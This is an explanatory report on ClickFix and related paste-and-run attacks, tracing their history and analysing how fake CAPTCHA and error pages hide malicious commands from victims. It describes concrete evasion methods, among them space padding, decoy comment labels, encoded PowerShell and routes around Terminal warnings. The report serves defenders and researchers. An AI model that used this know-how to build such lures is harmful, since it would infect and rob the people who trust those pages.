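# ClickFix and Paste-and-Run Attacks as Evidence of How Well People Judge Commands

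## How paste-and-run attacks work and how they spread

In a paste-and-run attack, an attacker persuades the victim to paste a command into their own computer and run it. The most common family, ClickFix, presents the command as the fix for an error or as a step in proving that the visitor is human. Criminals began using it in large email campaigns in early 2024, and hackers working for three governments tried it within a year. By spring 2026 it dominated malware delivery in the attacks that the security firm ReliaQuest examined, as Palmer reported in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026).

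The attacker usually doesn't need a flaw in the victim's software. The victim opens a window, pastes a line of text and presses Enter, and could stop at any point before that last step. Each infection therefore means that the victim either misjudged the command or didn't judge it at all, so these attacks are plentiful but messy evidence of how well people can tell what a command will do. People who use AI agents, systems that act on a computer and may ask permission before running a command, now routinely face a similar judgement.

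### Commands, terminals and the clipboard

A command is a line of text that makes the operating system do something, such as download a file or start a program. People who use icons and menus can go years without typing one. Programmers and administrators type them all day in a window called a terminal. On Windows, the terminal usually runs PowerShell, a Microsoft command language that can do in one line most of what a user could do by hand.

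Windows users can also run a command more quickly through the Run dialog, a small box that opens when they press the Windows key and R together. It executes one line of text, up to about 259 characters. Microsoft (2025) suspects that attackers favour it because most of their targets don't know what it is for.

The clipboard is the part of a computer's memory that holds whatever the user last copied. Ctrl+V pastes it (Command+V on a Mac). The clipboard normally has no window of its own, so people find out what is in it by pasting. Web pages can also write to the clipboard when a visitor clicks something, using small programs in a language called JavaScript. Many honest sites do this for a "copy" button.

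### One incident from start to finish

Most victims reach the attackers' page through an email, an advertisement, or a hacked website, and Microsoft gives examples of each. In June 2025, one group posed as the US Social Security Administration and sent emails with a "Download Statement" button that led through a Google advertising link to the attackers' page. On some sites that stream pirated films, pressing play opened a scam page in a new tab, and such redirects could take tens of thousands of people a day to scam pages. Another group switched from email to hacking legitimate websites in March 2025. Visitors briefly saw the real page before a fake verification check replaced it.

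Group-IB, a security company, investigated a typical case in August 2024. The lure, meaning the page or message that gives the victim a reason to run the command, was a copy of Google's reCAPTCHA "I'm not a robot" box on a hijacked domain. When the victim clicked the box, a script copied a PowerShell command to the clipboard without showing anything on the screen. A pop-up then displayed instructions to open the Run dialog (Windows+R), paste the command (Ctrl+V) and press Enter.

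Microsoft analyzed the code of a similar page, which imitated the "verify you are human" check from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from automated traffic. Ticking the box started an animated spinner, but the page checked nothing. The tick also sent a hidden signal to the rest of the page, which triggered a script that copied the command to the clipboard.

In the August 2024 case, everything after the victim pressed Enter happened out of sight. PowerShell started mshta, a Windows program that runs scripts, and pointed it at an address on the attackers' server. The file there was a clean Windows program with a script added to the end. Mshta skipped the program and ran the script. After two layers of script, another PowerShell command, running in a hidden window, downloaded an archive, unpacked it and started the first file inside. That file was Lumma Stealer, an infostealer,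 which is malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Group-IB argues that the sessions matter more than the passwords. A session cookie shows a site that the user has already logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password or the second factor.

The payload, the malicious program that the command fetches or starts, depends on who runs the campaign. Some attackers install remote-access tools to control the machine, while others want a ransom. In July 2025 US agencies warned that the Interlock ransomware group used fake CAPTCHA pages to gain initial access, and Group-IB says the ransom note usually appears weeks after the paste. A victim may well never connect the two, and so may not learn from even a disastrous mistake.

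### Why the browser and the antivirus program let it through

Much security software checks incoming files. Email filters inspect attachments, and browsers check downloads. A paste-and-run attack can work without sending a malicious file through either. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in defenders' shared catalogue of attack methods, lists email filtering and browser sandboxing (which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer) among the protections that the technique may bypass.

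The browser detects only that a page wrote text to the clipboard after a click, which is also what a copy button does. Pogorelec explained in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (2026) that the download happens later, in the terminal, where Chrome's download checks can't inspect it.

Antivirus programs also have trouble detecting these attacks, as Proofpoint's *From Clipboard to Compromise* described early on. They are poor at inspecting the clipboard, and the victim starts the code by hand, without a suspicious file. The code starts PowerShell or mshta, both Microsoft programs, which run with the user's permissions. Later stages often run only in memory and are seldom saved to disk as ordinary program files.

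macOS normally quarantines a downloaded app, checks its signature and looks for Apple's approval. A command run in Terminal, the Mac's built-in command-line program, can bypass parts of that process because the user never opens a downloaded app, as Microsoft (2026) explained in its account of one Mac campaign.

The attack can still be detected. Windows keeps a history of what people have run from the Run dialog, and monitoring software can flag a PowerShell process that starts there and immediately contacts an unfamiliar server. Even so, in early 2025 Microsoft was finding thousands of affected devices a month among machines that had such monitoring. The monitoring also mostly works after the user has pressed Enter. Apple and Google did not add warnings for pasted and copied commands until 2026, so for most of the attack's history the user was almost the only check before a command ran.

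### From self-XSS to ClickFix

Tricking people into running pasted code is older than ClickFix. Scammers used to persuade people to paste JavaScript into their browser's address bar, often by promising a virtual reward or a way to hack a website. Around 2011, browser makers made the address bar much harder to abuse, and the scammers moved to the developer console, a panel where programmers test code. Security researchers call this kind of attack self-XSS (self cross-site scripting) because the victim runs the hostile script against themselves. Firefox and Chrome responded with warnings, and Facebook put a notice in the console. The damage from self-XSS generally stays inside a web account, whereas a system command can reach everything the user can reach on the computer.

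Who first adapted the trick to the operating system is a little unclear. Some histories of ClickFix date its first version to October 2023, but Proofpoint, the security firm that coined the name, starts its account in March 2024. The earlier date matches a page that Group-IB places at about 19 October 2023, which imitated Cloudflare's check and had visitors copy and run code to prove that they weren't robots. Group-IB describes it as less mature than later versions. The two accounts are compatible, because Proofpoint's dates record when its own researchers saw the technique in active campaigns, and the first known mass mailing came in March 2024. Group-IB thinks the later attacks probably evolved from the early page, but more than four months separate them, so someone else could have had the same idea independently.

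A spam distributor that Proofpoint tracks as TA571 sent that mass mailing of over 100,000 messages to thousands of organisations on 1 March 2024. Each message had an attachment that opened as an imitation Word page and showed an error about a missing extension. A "How to fix" button copied the command. In early April the operators of ClearFake, who plant false notices on hacked websites, adopted the method and told visitors to install a "root certificate". Later that month Proofpoint found hacked sites with a different notice, about a faulty browser update, and named that cluster of activity ClickFix.

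The original ClickFix campaign barely worked. Its payload server went offline within days of the discovery, and by 15 May the ClearFake notice had replaced its own. But by the autumn, so many other attackers were using the method that Proofpoint's *Security Brief* applied the name "ClickFix" to the technique as a whole.

Error messages were the usual pretext until August 2024, when attackers on video-streaming sites began using a fake CAPTCHA. In mid-September a security researcher published a working imitation on the code-sharing site GitHub for "educational purposes", and within days Proofpoint saw it in malicious email. By late 2024 sellers on criminal forums were offering page builders that spared attackers the design work. These came with a choice of template and language and cost $200 to $1,500 a month, according to Microsoft.

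State-backed groups tried it too. Proofpoint's *Around the World in 90 Days* covers four of them:

| Group | Country | First seen using it | Targets | Reason given for the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA422 (APT28) | Russia | 17 October 2024 | Ukrainian government | A reCAPTCHA in front of a spreadsheet |
| TA450 (MuddyWater) | Iran | 13 November 2024 | At least 39 organisations in the Middle East | An urgent Microsoft security update |
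| UNK_RemoteRogue | Russia (suspected) | 9 December 2024 | Two organisations linked to an arms manufacturer | Access to a Word document |
| TA427 (Kimsuky) | North Korea | January 2025 | Fewer than five organisations, in the think-tank sector | Registration to read a document |

UNK_RemoteRogue's page linked to a YouTube tutorial on running PowerShell, so its operators evidently expected targets who had never opened PowerShell. Most of these groups ran one such campaign and went back to their usual methods, and Proofpoint could not say why. TA427 did return to the technique in April 2025, which is some evidence that it had not failed outright. The state campaigns show that the method was easy to add to an existing operation, but they are weak evidence that it worked better than the alternatives.

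The attacks then spread to Macs. A campaign that Microsoft traces to late May 2025 imitated the US internet provider Spectrum and delivered an infostealer called Atomic macOS Stealer. Its page carelessly gave Mac users the instructions for Windows, although the clipboard held a Mac command, so a victim would have had to work out where to paste it. The Mac operation that Microsoft described in August 2026 was far more careful. It had more than 250 domains, and its servers profiled each visitor's browser and graphics hardware before sending anything. They sent the command only to visitors who appeared to be genuine Mac users, and showed security scanners a blank or harmless page.

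Attackers were still changing the technique in late 2026. CrashFix, a variant that Microsoft (2026) identified in January, crashes the browser and then offers the command as the repair, so the victim has a real fault to fix. In October, The Hacker News' *ClickFix Smuggles Payloads Through Browser Cache to Bypass Windows Run Limits* (2026) reported attacks that placed the malicious script in the browser's cache, where the browser keeps files from pages it has loaded, before the victim ran the command. One campaign returned to self-XSS and, like the old scams, baited victims with a chance to cheat somebody else. *ClickFix moves into the browser* (Gallagher, 2026) described victims who pasted JavaScript into Chrome's address bar, or into a browser extension, after reading a "leaked" report of a flaw that would supposedly let them collect extra cryptocurrency.

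### The four steps of judging a command

Command comprehension is the ability to tell from a command and its setting what it will do, well enough to decide whether to run it. It takes four steps:

1. Notice that the thing is a command.
2. Read it.
3. Predict its effect.
4. Compare that effect with the reason given for running it.

The August 2024 case illustrates each of them. Someone who took Windows+R, Ctrl+V, Enter as part of the human check could easily fail to notice the command, since no text appears until the paste. Most people would have learned very little from reading it, because everything after the name of PowerShell and a short option was in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unbroken string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The decoded text was a short command to start mshta with a web address. To predict its effect, a person has to know that mshta will run a script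 it finds at the address. Comparing that effect with the stated purpose is then easy, because proving that you are human doesn't require a program from a stranger's server.

A person can judge a command adequately without understanding all of it, provided they notice it and make at least a rough guess about what it will do. Someone who had never heard of mshta but realised that the line would start a program could still have asked why a CAPTCHA needed one.

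An infection does not show how the victim judged the command, or whether they judged it at all. Someone who never realised they had pasted anything ends up with the same malware as someone who read the command, understood half of it and trusted the page. Refusals are also hard to interpret. A visitor who closes the tab because the web address looks wrong has judged where the command came from, and may be no better at judging its text than someone who pressed Enter.

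## How the page keeps the user from reading the command

A victim reads the attackers' explanation before any command appears on the screen. By the time they open a window and paste, they believe that a document won't load or that a website needs proof they are human, and the keystrokes seem like part of the solution. Attackers put much of their design work into keeping the victim from noticing and reading the command, which are the first two steps in judging it. A well-chosen pretext can also interfere with the last step, comparing what the command does with the reason for running it.

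### A fault and its repair

An early example is TA571's fake Word error about a missing extension, which had two buttons, "How to fix" and "Auto-fix". Clicking "How to fix" changed the error message into instructions to open PowerShell and right-click inside its window. Clicking "Auto-fix" opened a File Explorer window containing a file named "fix.msi" or "fix.vbs". Both routes led to malware. The victim could choose how to make the repair, but both buttons implied that a repair was needed.

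Proofpoint argues that people act without considering the risk because they see the problem and the solution together, in what looks like an official notice from their own system. In its 2025 account of ClickFix, Microsoft adds that the technique exploits people's tendency to fix minor technical problems themselves. The analysts inferred this from the pages and had no data on what victims were thinking, but their explanations fit the range of early lures, which included the missing extension, the missing certificate, the faulty browser update and a copy of Chrome's "Aw, Snap!" crash page.

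The repair pretext can also work on someone who reads part of the command. A user who has been told that an extension is missing expects the fix to download and install something, so a web address in the pasted line is roughly what they would expect to see. A CAPTCHA gives them no reason to expect a download, so operators who use a fake one have more reason to hide the text.

Some attackers make the page look broken. Censys' *ErrTraffic* describes a kit that a seller advertised on Russian-language forums for about $800. Censys, a company that scans the internet for servers, obtained the kit's source code from a badly configured installation. About a second after a visitor arrives at a hacked site, a script replaces the readable text with junk characters. It also tilts the page, drains the colour, and makes everything shift when the mouse moves. The script scrambles any new text the site loads,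 and leaves only the box offering the fix legible.

In one of the kit's modes, the box blames a missing system font for the junk characters on the page. The newer version can pair this with instructions for opening Windows Terminal, pasting a command and pressing Enter. The attackers scrambled the text themselves, so a visitor who checks the page will find evidence that supports the diagnosis. The scrambling also leaves the visitor nothing else on the page to read. Censys found only five servers running the kit, so this lure is extreme rather than typical.

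### Borrowed authority and the CAPTCHA habit

A fake CAPTCHA can work without a pretended fault. People already do odd tasks for real CAPTCHAs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, without asking what the tasks are for. Pressing three keyboard shortcuts is stranger, but a visitor who has passed hundreds of CAPTCHAs may take it for a new kind.

Attackers learned to show fake CAPTCHAs when users would expect real ones. *CAPTCHAgeddon*, a history of the fake CAPTCHA by the browser-security company Guardio, reports that the first ones were pop-up ads that interrupted people on streaming and download sites. Later operators put them on hacked websites, where they appeared at points when a check would seem normal, such as a first visit or just before a download. Some copied news articles, blurred the text and told readers to verify themselves to see the rest. The wording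 also changed, from a plain request to verify to warnings about a suspicious IP address or unusual activity. Guardio believes the pressure made more people comply, but gives no figures.

The attackers also copied the look of trusted organisations. The fake Cloudflare check carries the company's logo. On some pages reached through advertisements, the attackers identified the site that had carried the advertisement and added its logo to the check. One fake page offered entry to a Discord chat server. *Attack Techniques* (2024), a post that the Microsoft engineer Eric Lawrence has kept updating on his blog, text/plain, includes a later attack that filled the whole screen with an imitation of Windows restarting for an update.

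Some of these tricks defeat the checks that security courses teach. On a hacked website, the address bar shows the address the visitor meant to visit. By June 2025, other attackers were hosting fake CAPTCHAs on a Google scripting service, so the page had a real google.com address. The emails in the Social Security campaign contained real links to the agency's social media accounts, and hovering over the main button did not reveal the destination because the link went through Google first. A careful person could have made all these checks and still ended up with the command on their clipboard.

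Guardio reports that by late 2024, fake CAPTCHAs had replaced most of the fake browser updates that criminals used to plant on hacked sites. Guardio thinks the fake CAPTCHAs were far more convincing. Unlike the fake updates, they also didn't require the victim to download a file, which browsers and antivirus programs inspect. Either advantage could have driven the change, so it is hard to tell how much the CAPTCHA pretext itself helped.

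The same problem affects another of Guardio's examples. Attackers posing as Booking.com emailed property owners a link to a branded login page, then sent them to a fake CAPTCHA without asking for a password. Guardio infers that the attackers trusted the CAPTCHA to convince more people than a login form would. It also notes that an infostealer collects all of a victim's passwords at once. That would be reason enough to prefer the CAPTCHA even if fewer people fell for it.

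### Instructions that don't mention a command

In the spring of 2024, TA571 removed all mention of copying and pasting from its instructions. Proofpoint explains that the victim doesn't need to know that anything is on the clipboard. The button has already put the command there, and the remaining steps are clicks and key presses. Someone who follows them can complete the attack without realizing that they are moving text, let alone a command.

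Other attackers renamed the window as well. A fake CAPTCHA described in Malwarebytes' *Fake CAPTCHA websites hijack your clipboard to install information stealers* (2025) told visitors to press Windows+R and then Ctrl+V "in the verification windows". People who had never used the Run dialog had no other name for the box that had just appeared. The attackers also told visitors they would see the words "I'm not a robot – reCAPTCHA Verification ID: 8253", and those words appeared. People normally have reason to trust instructions that correctly describe what will happen.

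Some attackers openly tell users to paste something. The ClearFake group's early notices had a visible "copy" button and steps for running the script by hand. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign it calls TerminalFix, whose operators had visitors copy and paste a "verification" command. Attackers can evidently find victims without hiding the paste, as long as the victims accept the reason for it.

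### What the user can see in each window

Whether a victim gets a chance to read the command depends heavily on where the attackers tell them to paste it. Attackers have mainly used four places on Windows.

| Where the victim pastes | How they get there | What they see before it runs | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, in the 2024 emails | Open PowerShell, then right-click | Nothing, if the paste ends in a line break | Ample |
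| Run dialog, before its 2026 redesign | Windows+R | The end of the text, in a narrow box | About 259 characters |
| File Explorer's address bar | A button on the page, or Ctrl+L | The end of the text, usually a file path | 2,048 characters |
| Windows Terminal | Windows+X, then I | The whole command, after a warning if it has several lines | Ample, with another warning above 5 KiB |

In TA571's first campaign, right-clicking in PowerShell pasted the command and ran it before the victim could read it, so the victim can't be said to have misread it. Microsoft's *Interaction settings in Windows Terminal* explains how this can happen. Most command-line programs treat the end of a line as the end of a command, so pasted text that contains a line break may run immediately. TA571's text presumably ended with one.

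Several of TA571's later commands ended by replacing the clipboard's contents with a single space, so a victim who became suspicious afterwards couldn't paste the command somewhere else and read it.

The original ClickFix notice had victims open PowerShell with administrator rights, which Windows asks the user to approve. This prompt appeared before they had pasted anything, and it concerned PowerShell, a genuine Microsoft program. Someone who believed the notice had no reason to refuse, so approving the prompt doesn't mean they ignored a safeguard.

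In the Run dialog, the victim has to press Enter after pasting, so the text stays on the screen for at least a moment. But the box is narrow and shows the end of the pasted text. Attackers therefore put the real command first and end with a comment, a note in code that the computer ignores, such as "I am not a robot". In PowerShell, a comment starts with #. The command scrolls out of view to the left, and the box appears to contain a harmless verification label. Splunk's *Beyond The Click* describes a version with a tick symbol in front of the label.

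Splunk's analysts also write that victims see only the label when they paste into a command prompt. That is doubtful, because the trick depends on the Run dialog's narrow box, and a command prompt wraps long text onto the next line. Microsoft has since rebuilt the box (*The new Run dialog*, 2026), so these accounts describe the version that Windows users had before May 2026.

The address bar at the top of a File Explorer window normally shows a folder's location, but Windows will also run a command typed there. Few people have any reason to know this. Researchers call an attack that uses this bar FileFix.

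In *Cache smuggling*, Hutchins (2025) analyzed one such attack. The attackers imitated a compliance check for the Fortinet software that many companies use for remote access. The victim saw a text box with the path to a program, apparently on the company's own network, and a button for opening File Explorer. Clicking either one copied a PowerShell command followed by 139 spaces and the path as a comment. When the victim pasted this into File Explorer's address bar, the bar scrolled to the end and displayed only the path.

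The path was a clever cover. If the program was already on the company's network, an administrator had presumably put it there, so the victim would have no reason to suspect a download. MalwareTech's *Passively Downloading Malware Payloads Via Image Caching* (2025), a follow-up on Hutchins's blog, notes that the padding lets the attacker choose which part of the text the user sees. The user would see much more only if File Explorer were stretched across a very large monitor.

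A victim of this attack could have gone through all four steps of judging a command and reasoned soundly, but about text that wasn't the command. They knew they were pasting something, and they could read the text, predict that it would open a program, and confirm that the page had asked for this.

Kaspersky's *FileFix* argues that people are much more likely to fall for this version than for the one that uses the Run dialog, because they use File Explorer every day and often paste paths into it. The reasoning is plausible, but Kaspersky does not support it with victim counts for the two versions.

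**Windows Terminal** is the newer program in which PowerShell usually runs on Windows 11. It displays the whole command and, by default, warns users who paste more than one line, letting them cancel or continue. Microsoft says the warning is meant to give people time to check commands that would otherwise run at once, and it recommends the setting to those who often paste from websites they don't trust.

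In 2024, Lawrence criticised this warning as a defence against paste-and-run attacks, pointing out that it only helps a user who suspects they might be under attack. The victim of a fake CAPTCHA has just followed instructions to open this window and paste into it, so being asked whether to continue may look like another step in the instructions.

The TerminalFix operators also used the window to reassure people after the paste. Their command cleared the screen, which removed the pasted text, and printed "Starting Cloudflare verification…" in cyan. It fetched and started the malware in the background, then printed "I am not a robot" and a Cloudflare ID in green, as if the check had passed.

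### What the attackers' choices show

Attackers gain nothing from a visitor who backs out before pressing Enter. If they take the trouble to hide something, they probably think that people who see it are more likely to back out. Some attackers collect data that could help them check this. ErrTraffic has a dashboard that shows page views, downloads and the conversion rate between them, and Microsoft found attack pages that reported infections to their operators over Telegram.

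This is still indirect evidence. An attacker with a dashboard may never run a proper comparison. Many attackers buy templates or copy each other, so a trick may be popular only because one early kit included it. Attackers may also choose a trick for its effect on security software, since nearly every change to what a person sees also affects what the software detects.

The most informative choices are therefore those that could help only against a human reader. The 139 spaces are one example, because software that inspects a command reads the whole string even when the beginning has scrolled out of view. The verification label is a better example because it makes the attackers easier to catch. Microsoft tells defenders to look for these labels in the Run dialog's history. The labels also take up space, and the one in the Malwarebytes example is 49 characters long, nearly a fifth of what the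 Run dialog accepts. Attackers kept using them despite both drawbacks, which suggests they think they would lose victims if people saw the bare command.

According to CyberMaterial's summary of research by the security company Acronis, one FileFix campaign stopped using the # sign because security tools checked for it. The operators instead put the spaces and the fake path in a variable, a named piece of data inside the script, so the victim still saw the same harmless path.

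However, the attackers' reasons for hiding the command may have little to do with whether victims could understand it. Proofpoint suggested that people using the Run dialog might have "second thoughts" and press Cancel when they saw the code. A person can have second thoughts without understanding the code, because they were expecting a CAPTCHA and the text looks like code. Hiding the command would prevent that reaction just as well as it would stop an expert from reading it. The labels and padding are therefore good evidence that attackers worry about victims noticing a command, but much weaker evidence that they worry about victims working out what it does.

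Guardio doubts that novices would react even that much. Discussing Macs, it asks why ordinary users who have never seen a command line would find one fishy. Both companies may be right about different people. Someone who knows that code can be dangerous may stop on seeing it, while someone who doesn't know what a terminal is for has nothing to compare the experience with. If so, a little knowledge would protect people even when they can't read the command.

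### From Terminal to Run and back again

The attackers' choice of window is harder to interpret because it has changed over time. The first lures sent victims to PowerShell. In spring 2024, TA571 alternated between PowerShell and the Run dialog, and Run later became the usual choice. In early 2026, some attackers went back to the terminal.

Proofpoint reported that the Run dialog originally took fewer steps than PowerShell, only four clicks or key combinations. But it gave the victim a glimpse of the code, while PowerShell ran the command unseen. If the attackers' main concern had been hiding the command, they would probably have stayed with PowerShell.

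Microsoft suggests that attackers moved to Run because the multi-line warning "might have deterred" victims. If that is right, a plain dialog box that doesn't explain what the command does or mention an attack put off enough people for criminals to change their methods. That would be encouraging for people who design warnings. But the four-step routine would also explain the move, as would the label trick, which works in a narrow box but fails in a terminal. Microsoft doesn't report how many people cancelled at the warning, so its explanation remains tentative.

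In February 2026 attackers returned to Windows Terminal in a large campaign that had victims press Windows+X and then I to open it. Microsoft's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), thought that Terminal blends in with administrators' normal work and "appears more trustworthy to users". This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account, in which attackers liked the Run dialog because most targets didn't know what it was for, and disliked Terminal because its warning put people off. An office worker who has watched the IT department use a terminal might well trust it more. Still, it is a little suspicious that Microsoft uses the victim's psychology to explain both the move away from Terminal and the move back.

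A simpler explanation for the use of Terminal is that it evades detection. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* gives this explanation in its title, and Microsoft's researchers made the same point alongside their remark about trust. By 2026 defenders had spent two years learning to watch the Run dialog, and they could disable it for staff who didn't need it. Pasting the command into Terminal avoids both measures.

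FileFix offers a similar benefit. Security Risk Advisors' *As ClickFix Continues to Surge* notes that Windows records text from the address bar in a different part of the registry, its settings database, so an investigator who searches only the Run history will miss it.

The Run dialog also limits the length of a command. MalwareTech argues that this forces many attackers to use crude download commands that security products easily detect. The address bar has room for about eight times as much text, and a terminal has room for far more. Microsoft says the advantage of the TerminalFix approach is that a long, multi-line script is more likely to run successfully. Attackers would have these reasons to move away from the Run dialog even if victims never read the command.

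Attackers can avoid Terminal's multi-line warning by writing a long PowerShell script as a single line, with semicolons between its parts. The example that Censys recovered from ErrTraffic is written this way. It is several times longer than the Run dialog allows but well under the 5 KiB at which Terminal warns about large pastes, so neither warning should appear with Terminal's default settings.

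TerminalFix is more of a problem for the deterrence theory if its scripts contain line breaks. Windows Terminal would then warn the victim by default, although someone who opened PowerShell in its older window wouldn't see the warning. TerminalFix's operators were apparently willing to lose whoever stopped there. They may have lost very few people, or the longer script may have been worth losing more, because the campaign targeted organisations and each infection could give the attackers a way into a whole network.

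The warning could have lost attackers some victims in 2024 even though they later returned to Terminal, because detection could have been losing them more by 2026. But their return counts against the idea that they depend on keeping the command out of sight, since Terminal shows the victim all of it. They may have given up very little by showing it. In the February campaign the pasted command was mostly encoded, so a victim who stopped to read it would have seen a long run of letters and digits.

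## What the pasted commands say and what a reader could learn from them

A victim who does see the whole command may find recognisable English words or hundreds of meaningless characters. Despite these differences, most commands do the same thing. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) compared commands from five groups of attack pages. In all five, a program that came with the computer contacted the attackers' server and ran whatever the server sent back.

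How much a reader could learn from a pasted command depends on the command and on the reader's experience. A novice has never knowingly used a command line. An occasional user has pasted commands from tutorials and recognises a few of the words, while a specialist writes or analyses scripts for a living. The amount these readers could learn differs greatly across three documented commands.

### A plain download command

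Proofpoint recorded the first command on 17 May 2024. It came from TA571, the spam distributor behind the fake Word error, and its text is not encoded.

| Part of the command | What it does |
|---|---|
| "start", "/min" and "powershell" | Opens PowerShell with its window minimised |
| A path ending in "or.hta" | Chooses a file name, in a folder that all the computer's users share |
| "invoke-webrequest", a web address ending in "header.png", and "outfile" | Downloads from the address and saves the result under the chosen name |
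| "start-process" | Opens the saved file |
| "Set-Clipboard" and a single space | Overwrites the copied command |
| "exit" | Closes PowerShell |

A novice could understand more of this than of most malicious commands, because Microsoft builds the names of PowerShell instructions from English words. "Web request", "out file" and "start process", in that order, nearly describe the attack. Someone who ignored those words could still pick out the web address. The address was the oddest part of one of TA571's commands from 28 May, which fetched its file from a domain ending in "dancer" although the email's attachment offered to install a "root certificate".

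An occasional user might also notice that the file has a picture's name on the server but the command saves it as an .hta file. Windows opens .hta files with mshta, the script-running program from the August 2024 case. Microsoft has seen other attackers give scripts the names of pictures, songs and videos. A specialist would recognise the trick and would see that wiping the clipboard doesn't repair a document.

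Even the specialist couldn't tell from the text what the downloaded file would do. Proofpoint traced it to DarkGate, malware that can record keystrokes and install other programs, but that name doesn't appear in the command. A second command from 28 May reveals slightly more. It unpacks an archive and starts a program called client32.exe, the usual name for the client of NetSupport, a remote-control product that criminals often abuse. A specialist could make a good guess from that, but would be relying on a file name the attackers chose.

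### An encoded command

ErrTraffic, the kit that scrambles web pages and then offers to fix them, produces a PowerShell line that hides nearly all of this. The line contains a short key, a string of hundreds of letters and digits, and a few instructions for combining the two. Censys published an example next to its decoded form. When the line runs, PowerShell does the following:

1. It takes the long string two characters at a time and turns each pair into a number.
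2. It combines each number with a character from the key, using an operation called XOR. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original, so the kit can use it to scramble the text and the victim's computer can use it to unscramble it.
3. It turns the results into letters, which spell out another command.
4. It runs that command, because the line ends with "iex", short for Invoke-Expression, an instruction to treat text as code.

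The hidden command generates a random name for a program, downloads the program from the attackers' server, runs it in a hidden window and closes the terminal. The web address in Censys' example contains the word "clickfix" twice, apparently to help the operators sort their statistics.

A novice can't see the web address, the download or the hidden window because they are all encoded in the long string. Someone who has never seen a legitimate command also can't know that such commands rarely look like this. An occasional user might realise that the command unpacks something contained in it. A specialist could tell within seconds that it decodes some text and runs it, which is already a good reason to stop.

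The specialist could also decode the line, because the victim's computer has to unscramble it unaided and so the key must be in the line too. Removing such layers by hand is tedious. *PowerDrive* (Ugarte, Maiorca and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that removes them one at a time and shows the analyst each step, and reports using it on thousands of PowerShell attacks. But few people trying to get past a broken web page will run an analysis tool first, and decoding this line reveals only that it downloads another file.

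That file could also be confusing. The payloads Censys found were legitimate remote-management programs with valid digital signatures from their makers. IT departments use such programs to look after staff computers. A person who checked the signature would learn that the program was genuine, but the danger was that a criminal would be controlling it.

### A Mac command and the script behind it

The third command comes from the 2025 campaign that imitated the internet provider Spectrum. CloudSEK's *AMOS variant distributed via ClickFix in Spectrum themed dynamic delivery campaign* reproduces the line the page put on a Mac user's clipboard. The line starts Bash, a program that runs commands, and has it fetch a script called install.sh and run it at once. A cluster of single-letter options keeps the download quiet and makes it follow redirects, as ThreatDown's *Atomic Stealer now using clipboard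 hijacking to target Macs* explains. In a comment at the end of the line, the attackers wrote that Cloudflare had authenticated "MacOS Verification #248187".

Microsoft's account of the same campaign lists eight actions that the copied command performs, including asking for the user's password, checking it and removing the macOS quarantine mark. In CloudSEK's copy, all eight are in install.sh and none is in the pasted text. Microsoft's list of technical indicators is consistent with this, since the address it gives for the command ends in install.sh. Microsoft's wording fairly describes what happens to the Mac, but it would be misleading as a description of what the victim could have read, because even a careful reader of the pasted text would have found no mention of a password.

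After the victim presses Enter, the script works through these steps:

1. It looks up the user's name and displays "System Password:".
2. It checks the answer with macOS's own directory service and asks again until the password is right.
3. It saves the password in a hidden file.
4. It downloads a program called "update".
5. It uses the password to remove the quarantine mark, then makes the program executable and runs it. The program is Atomic macOS Stealer.

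The check also makes the prompt more convincing. If a cautious user typed a wrong password as a test, the script would reject it, as a real system prompt would.

Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* describes a later incident with almost the same sequence, except that the line the victim pasted was encoded, which hid the web address. The password request was again in the downloaded script, so decoding the pasted line would not have revealed it.

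A novice could see a web address and a reassuring label in the Spectrum command. The page imitates Spectrum, the label mentions Cloudflare, and the domain runs together "apple", "mac" and "ios". A suspicious reader might ask why an Apple-sounding site is handling Cloudflare's check for Spectrum, but a less suspicious reader would see three familiar company names.

An occasional user might find the command more reassuring than a novice would, because some well-known developer tools have install commands of the same form. A specialist would see immediately that the command runs a script the user has not seen, but would have no more warning of the password theft than the novice.

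### The signs a layperson can read

A reader can recognize some of the useful signs in these commands without knowing how to program, but a small change to the command can hide most of them.

| Sign | Where a layperson could see it | How attackers hide it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | In TA571's command and the Spectrum command | ErrTraffic encodes it; another group splits "https" into "http" and "s" |
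| A hidden or minimised window | In ErrTraffic's command after decoding, as "WindowStyle Hidden" | They shorten it to "-w h" or "-wi mi" |
| A download that will start by itself | In TA571's command, as "outfile" and "start-process" | They use abbreviations such as "iex" |
| A request for a password | On the screen, after the Spectrum script has started | They leave it out of the pasted text |

The password request is probably the easiest sign to understand, but it appears only after the script has started running. In the Spectrum campaign, the script downloaded the stealer only after it had a working password, so a victim who closed the window at the prompt should have escaped the infection. Another script could steal files before asking for the password.

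The victim can see the web address before pressing Enter, at least when the attackers haven't encoded it. Research on phishing emails suggests that many people won't examine it. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025), 2,673 people played an office worker sorting through an inbox. With an ordinary email program, 74% of the phishing attempts succeeded. When the program displayed the link's address again and asked for confirmation, 57% still succeeded. The rate fell to 35% only when participants had to do something with the address, such as retype the domain, before they could continue.

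People also misread addresses they look at. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) recorded only two participants hovering over a link in a phishing email to check where it led, and both reported the email. Most of the others saw the real address only in the browser, after clicking, and many of them were still fooled by domains such as one beginning "docs-google". *Falling for Phishing* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which most people expected an address to lead to whichever organisation it named, wherever the name appeared in it. Those people would probably expect the Spectrum command to contact Apple.

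These results may underestimate how well people can judge pasted commands. The participants had to decide whether an address was the right one, which requires knowing how addresses work. The victim of a fake CAPTCHA only has to notice that the command contains an address and wonder why proving they are human requires a download. That should be much easier, although none of these studies tested it. Most of that advantage disappears when the command is presented as a repair, because the victim already expects a download.

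### What obfuscation does to readers and to software

Obfuscation means rewriting a command so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or detect. Attackers can do this in many ways besides encoding the whole text. The first group of pages that Recorded Future describes imitated the accounting software QuickBooks and later the property site Zillow. This group is useful here because its operators used both plain and obfuscated versions of the same attack.

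Even a short, unencoded command can be hard to read. One very short version opens PowerShell in a minimised window, downloads a script from the attackers' domain and runs it. The operators abbreviated every instruction, so a layperson could recognise little except the domain. TA571's command is several times longer but much easier to understand.

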